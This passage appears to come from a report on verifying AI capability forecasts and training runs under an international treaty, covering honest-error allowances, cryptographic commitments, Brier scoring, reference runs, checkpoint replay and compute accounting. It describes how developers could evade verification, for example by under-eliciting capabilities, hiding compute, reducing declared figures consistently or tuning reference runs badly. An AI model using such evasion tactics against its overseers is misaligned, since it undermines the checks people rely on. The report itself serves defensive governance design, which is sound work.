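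A treaty could therefore tie different duties to different parts of the forecast. The highest plausible tier would determine the security required from the start, while the provisional tier would determine inspections and extra tests, which the parties can arrange more quickly. The developer in the example would protect its weights as a tier 3 model but would not need inspectors on site unless the checkpoint raised its forecast. Developers with large forecasting errors would still find this expensive, which gives them a reason to forecast better.

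### How to treat an honest mistake

Even a developer that follows the rules will sometimes under-declare. The parties to the nuclear test treaty agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year but did not define "slight". An AI treaty could base a definition on known forecasting errors. If the forecast is 40% and the median error is 4.3 points, models that cross the boundary will finish less than 3 points above it on average, and only about one in 70 of them will score 60% or more. The treaty could therefore excuse a score of 52% but require the developer to explain a score of 65%.

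The parties would also have to decide how many mistakes to excuse. A developer that makes ten declarations, each with a 10% risk of being too low, will under-declare once on average. If inspectors investigated after three under-declarations in ten runs, they would investigate an honest developer about 7% of the time, and one whose real risk was 30% per run about 62% of the time. Few developers train ten models near a tier boundary in a year, so gathering this evidence could take several years.

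The allowance should protect the developer only from a penalty. A model that scores 52% is just as dangerous whether or not the forecast was honest, so the developer should apply every tier 3 precaution as soon as it has the result.

For larger or repeated errors, the parties need options between ignoring the error and accusing a state of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. The verifying party first asks for clarification, then investigates the site or activity in more depth, and then asks for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it can demand a pause while it investigates, and the parties can impose part of a penalty. The paper also points to the standing expert commissions that past arms treaties relied on to settle misunderstandings.

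### Waiting after an upward revision

When a country raised a planned nuclear yield past 50 kilotons, the other side regained its full 200 days to prepare. An AI treaty could have a similar rule. If tier 3 requires 60 days' notice and the example developer revises its declaration to tier 3 on day 43, it would have to pause training until day 103. In those 60 days, its 20,000 chips could have given the run 28.8 million chip-hours, more than two thirds of what the whole run needs, although they could do other work during the pause.

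A long pause gives inspectors time to arrive, but it also gives the developer a reason not to find out that its model is stronger than expected. The developer could avoid finding out by testing less often or putting less effort into elicitation. The treaty should set the test dates in advance and let the verifying party check the elicitation. It could also let training continue briefly after a revision, if nobody uses the model except to test it and inspectors arrive within days.

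Even with the waiting period, a developer can benefit from declaring low. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of having to revise. If it declares tier 3, it waits 60 days. If it declares tier 2, it waits 60 days only if it revises, so its expected wait is 0.3 × 60 = 18 days. For a developer with a 10% chance of revision, the wait after a revision would have to be 600 days to make the two expected waits equal. A pause in the middle of a run costs more per day than a wait before it, but probably not ten times as much, so a treaty would need other ways to keep forecasts honest.

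### Who gains from a false declaration

A developer gains from declaring a lower tier than it expects if the higher tier would bring delays, inspectors or a rival's veto. Its government may gain too, if it wants the company to stay ahead or wants other countries to underestimate the country's progress. Other countries therefore cannot rely on the government to catch a dishonest declaration before passing it on.

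Developers and states can also benefit from declaring a higher tier than they expect. If the treaty punishes only under-declaration, a cautious developer will declare the highest tier every time. A company might want investors to think its next model will be exceptional, and a government might want to look stronger than it is in negotiations. A state could also declare tier 3 for many harmless runs to draw inspectors away from a dangerous one.

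A rival government verifying a forecast might want access to the developer's methods, and could get it by treating an honest mistake as cheating. Defining a slight breach numerically would make this harder.

### Comparing the parts of a declaration

Belfield suggests checking the figures in a declaration against each other. A run's training time, compute, amount of data and expected capability are related, so they should "line up". Other governments can have more confidence in each figure if the figures are consistent, and can ask questions if they aren't.

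The example developer declared 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which imply 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its declared 20,000 chips could supply that much in the declared 87 days. If it had declared 40 days, the chips could have supplied only 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifying party could ask whether the developer had more chips elsewhere. The verifying party could check the tier by using Zhang and colleagues' method to compare the forecast with the attainable score for models with the same compute.

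This check catches a false declaration only if its figures are inconsistent. A dishonest developer could pass it by reducing every figure together, declaring 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.7 trillion tokens and 29 days. To detect that, the verifying party would need outside evidence, such as the cluster's power use after day 29.

A model's training inputs also don't fully determine its tier. A developer with a much better training method could declare all its inputs truthfully and still declare too low a tier. The figures would look normal because the verifying party would be comparing them with models trained by older methods.

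### Registering a forecast

A developer that publishes its forecast before training, as Marin did for its loss forecasts, cannot change it afterwards. A company that does not want competitors to see its expected scores can register them without revealing them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that bind someone to a piece of data without disclosing it.

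To register a forecast of 40%, the developer writes the forecast, the method behind it and a long random number in a file. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and sends the string to the verifying party before training starts. Finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. After the final test, the developer reveals the file, and the verifying party hashes it again to confirm that nothing has changed. Without the random number, anyone who knew the rest of the file could try every score from 0 to 100 and see which one produced the string.

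The declared tier would have to stay open, since a sealed tier would give no warning. The treaty should allow only one sealed forecast per run. Otherwise a developer could register forecasts of 40% and 60% and reveal whichever turned out right.

Registration proves when the developer made a forecast but not whether it believed it. A developer that privately expected 55% could still register 40%.

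### Scoring forecasts over many runs

It takes a series of forecasts to reveal a bias. Belfield makes a related point about reputation, that outsiders could compare companies that gave accurate and precise information with those that were vague.

If developers declare a probability p of reaching tier 3, the parties can score it with

penalty = (p − r)²

where r is 1 if the model reached tier 3 and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, and a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by giving its real belief. If a developer believes the chance is 37% and declares 37%, its average penalty is 0.23. If it declares 5%, its average penalty is 0.34.

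The verifying party can learn faster from forecast scores than from tiers, because it can see how far each one missed. Suppose a developer always declares 5 points less than it expects. The random part of the average error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the number of runs before the bias is twice as large as the random part is

n = (2σ/5)²

Detecting this bias takes about 7 runs if a developer's median error is 4.3 points, but about 155 if it is 21 points, which is more than a company is likely to train near a tier boundary in decades. Scoring is therefore useful only for developers that already forecast fairly well, and a developer could hide a bias by making its forecasts erratic. The parties could discourage this by requiring developers with large past errors to leave a wider margin.

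A good record also doesn't prove that the next forecast is honest. A developer could report nine ordinary runs truthfully and lie about the tenth. It could improve its record with easy forecasts for models far below the boundary. It could also make a low forecast appear correct by making little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities, so the verifying party should run or supervise the final test.

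Past forecasts are also of little help when the developer changes its method, as the designers of Castle Bravo did when they switched fuels.

### A small run for a new method

For a new training method, the treaty could require a reference run, in which the developer trains one small model with the new method and another with the old one. The verifying party would then test both and measure the difference. It could also choose the random seeds, so that the developer can't pick a lucky or unlucky result.

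These runs need not take much compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts for the largest Delphi model stabilized once the small models reached about 0.2% of its compute. When the small models went up to only 0.03%, the forecast missed by 6.6 points, the largest error for their best method. For the example developer, 0.2% is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which its cluster can do in about four hours. Three seeds for each method would take about a day.

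Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. A reference run would let developers try new methods while still giving other countries some information about the methods' effects.

Small runs can miss improvements that only matter at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times for developers using the most compute, and much smaller gains for those training small models. It warns that an important innovation can look modest in a small run, so developers may not recognise it until they have used a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has so far favoured large runs, but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large runs. If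 so, the pattern could weaken when compute becomes scarce.

Two reference runs of different sizes would reveal part of this effect. In Davidson's invented example, a method is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a second run at 10²² FLOP would show a gain of about 1.8, and extending the trend to 10²⁵ would predict the gain of 4. The prediction would fail if the method had no effect below a certain size.

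A dishonest developer could also tune the new method badly in the reference run so that it looked no better than the old one. The verifying party could compare the settings with those of the main run, but good settings change with model size, so the party would need considerable expertise to spot the trick.

### What inspectors can confirm about a run

The checks so far rely on the developer's inputs being true. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verifying those inputs into several questions, including whether the developer ran the training it declared, whether it used its known chips for anything else, and whether it has hidden data centres.

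The developer gives inspectors its code, data and checkpoints so that they can verify the training. The inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether they get approximately the same result. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments between checkpoints, inspectors who repeat 50 segments have a 92% chance of finding at least one false segment. The chance falls to 39% if only 1% are false.

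A developer could try to join pieces of different runs into one convincing record. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random initial weights and a random order of data, and by checking that each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training text best. They can also check that the checkpoints' performance follows the usual shape of a scaling law, although Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain.

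Post-training is harder to check than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model often generates its own training data as it trains, so inspectors cannot require the developer to shuffle all the data in advance. Yet post-training can change a model's tier with little extra compute.

To look for undeclared work, inspectors can compare the chip-hours a company had available with the chip-hours its declared training needed. The second figure is the declared number of operations divided by the number each chip actually performs in an hour.

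At 40% of peak speed, the example developer's declared run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 41.7 million chip-hours, almost exactly what 20,000 chips supply in 87 days. If the developer actually achieved 50%, the run would need only 33.3 million chip-hours, leaving 8.4 million, enough for a secret run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the inspectors assumed 50% for everyone, they would catch this developer but wrongly suspect an honest one that achieved only 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best speed achievable in practice, helping less efficient developers reach it, and comparing the chips' power use with the pattern expected from the declared work.

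Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A short period of fine-tuning could fall within the margin of error, so a verifying party might confirm nearly all of a run's compute and still miss the part that moved the model into tier 3.

To check the result, inspectors also need to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using secure areas of a chip to show that the tested weights match those the developer trained or deployed. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced government.

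### How ready the methods are

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought that new security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, while separate devices attached to data-centre networks might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart had also concluded that most verification methods needed years of research, though they noted that physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

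*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording network traffic and repeating parts of the work on two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also uses traffic as evidence of what a cluster did, but leaves open how to judge whether the work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is based on measurements from an Nvidia H200, which is far smaller in scale than a cluster of 20,000 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development.

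None of these methods can show what a developer expected before training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the properties of a training run among the claims that could be verified, but a forecast is a belief about the run. If a developer privately expects 55% and declares 40%, the evidence is in its internal documents and what its staff know.

Interviews and whistleblowers may therefore be the best way to detect a dishonest forecast. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office controlled by the verifying party, where the employees can check declarations against what they know. Every visit would last the same time so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, but only a few might know the real forecast, and a company could choose them for their loyalty.

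Whistleblower programmes and interviews are much closer to being ready than the technical methods. They have long been used in other fields, and Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective. Employees would need legal protection, however, especially when the verifying party is a rival government.

### Checking a forecast without revealing the method

The evidence for a forecast is among a developer's most valuable secrets. To show how it got 40%, the developer would have to reveal its small models, data mix, training settings and fitted curve. A competitor could use these to copy the developer's method and learn which of its experiments had worked. The data can also be sensitive because, as Belfield notes, companies may have paid for exclusive datasets, and disclosure could provide evidence for copyright lawsuits.

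The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relies on supervised access. Staff of the treaty's technical body could examine code and data, with controls to prevent copying, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. But the body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and an inspector could still remember an important idea.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together, where programs can examine secret data without either side seeing it. The developer would send the small runs behind its forecast there in encrypted form. An agreed program would repeat some of them, refit the curve and check whether the curve predicts a score near 40%. The verifying party would learn only whether the forecast passed.

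Passing a check by an agreed program would show that the forecast follows from the evidence the developer submitted. But the developer might have left out small training runs that pointed to a higher score, and inspectors would need its compute records or information from its staff to find them. Fitting a scaling law also involves judgement, such as deciding which models to exclude, and the program might reject a sound forecast based on a new method.

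The parties would also have to limit the number of questions. If the verifying party could repeatedly ask whether the forecast was above a number of its choice, seven yes-or-no answers would reveal any whole-number score from 0 to 100. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests should normally reveal only whether the developer complied, and that inspectors should receive more information only when they have a specific reason for suspicion. They warn that even a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm.
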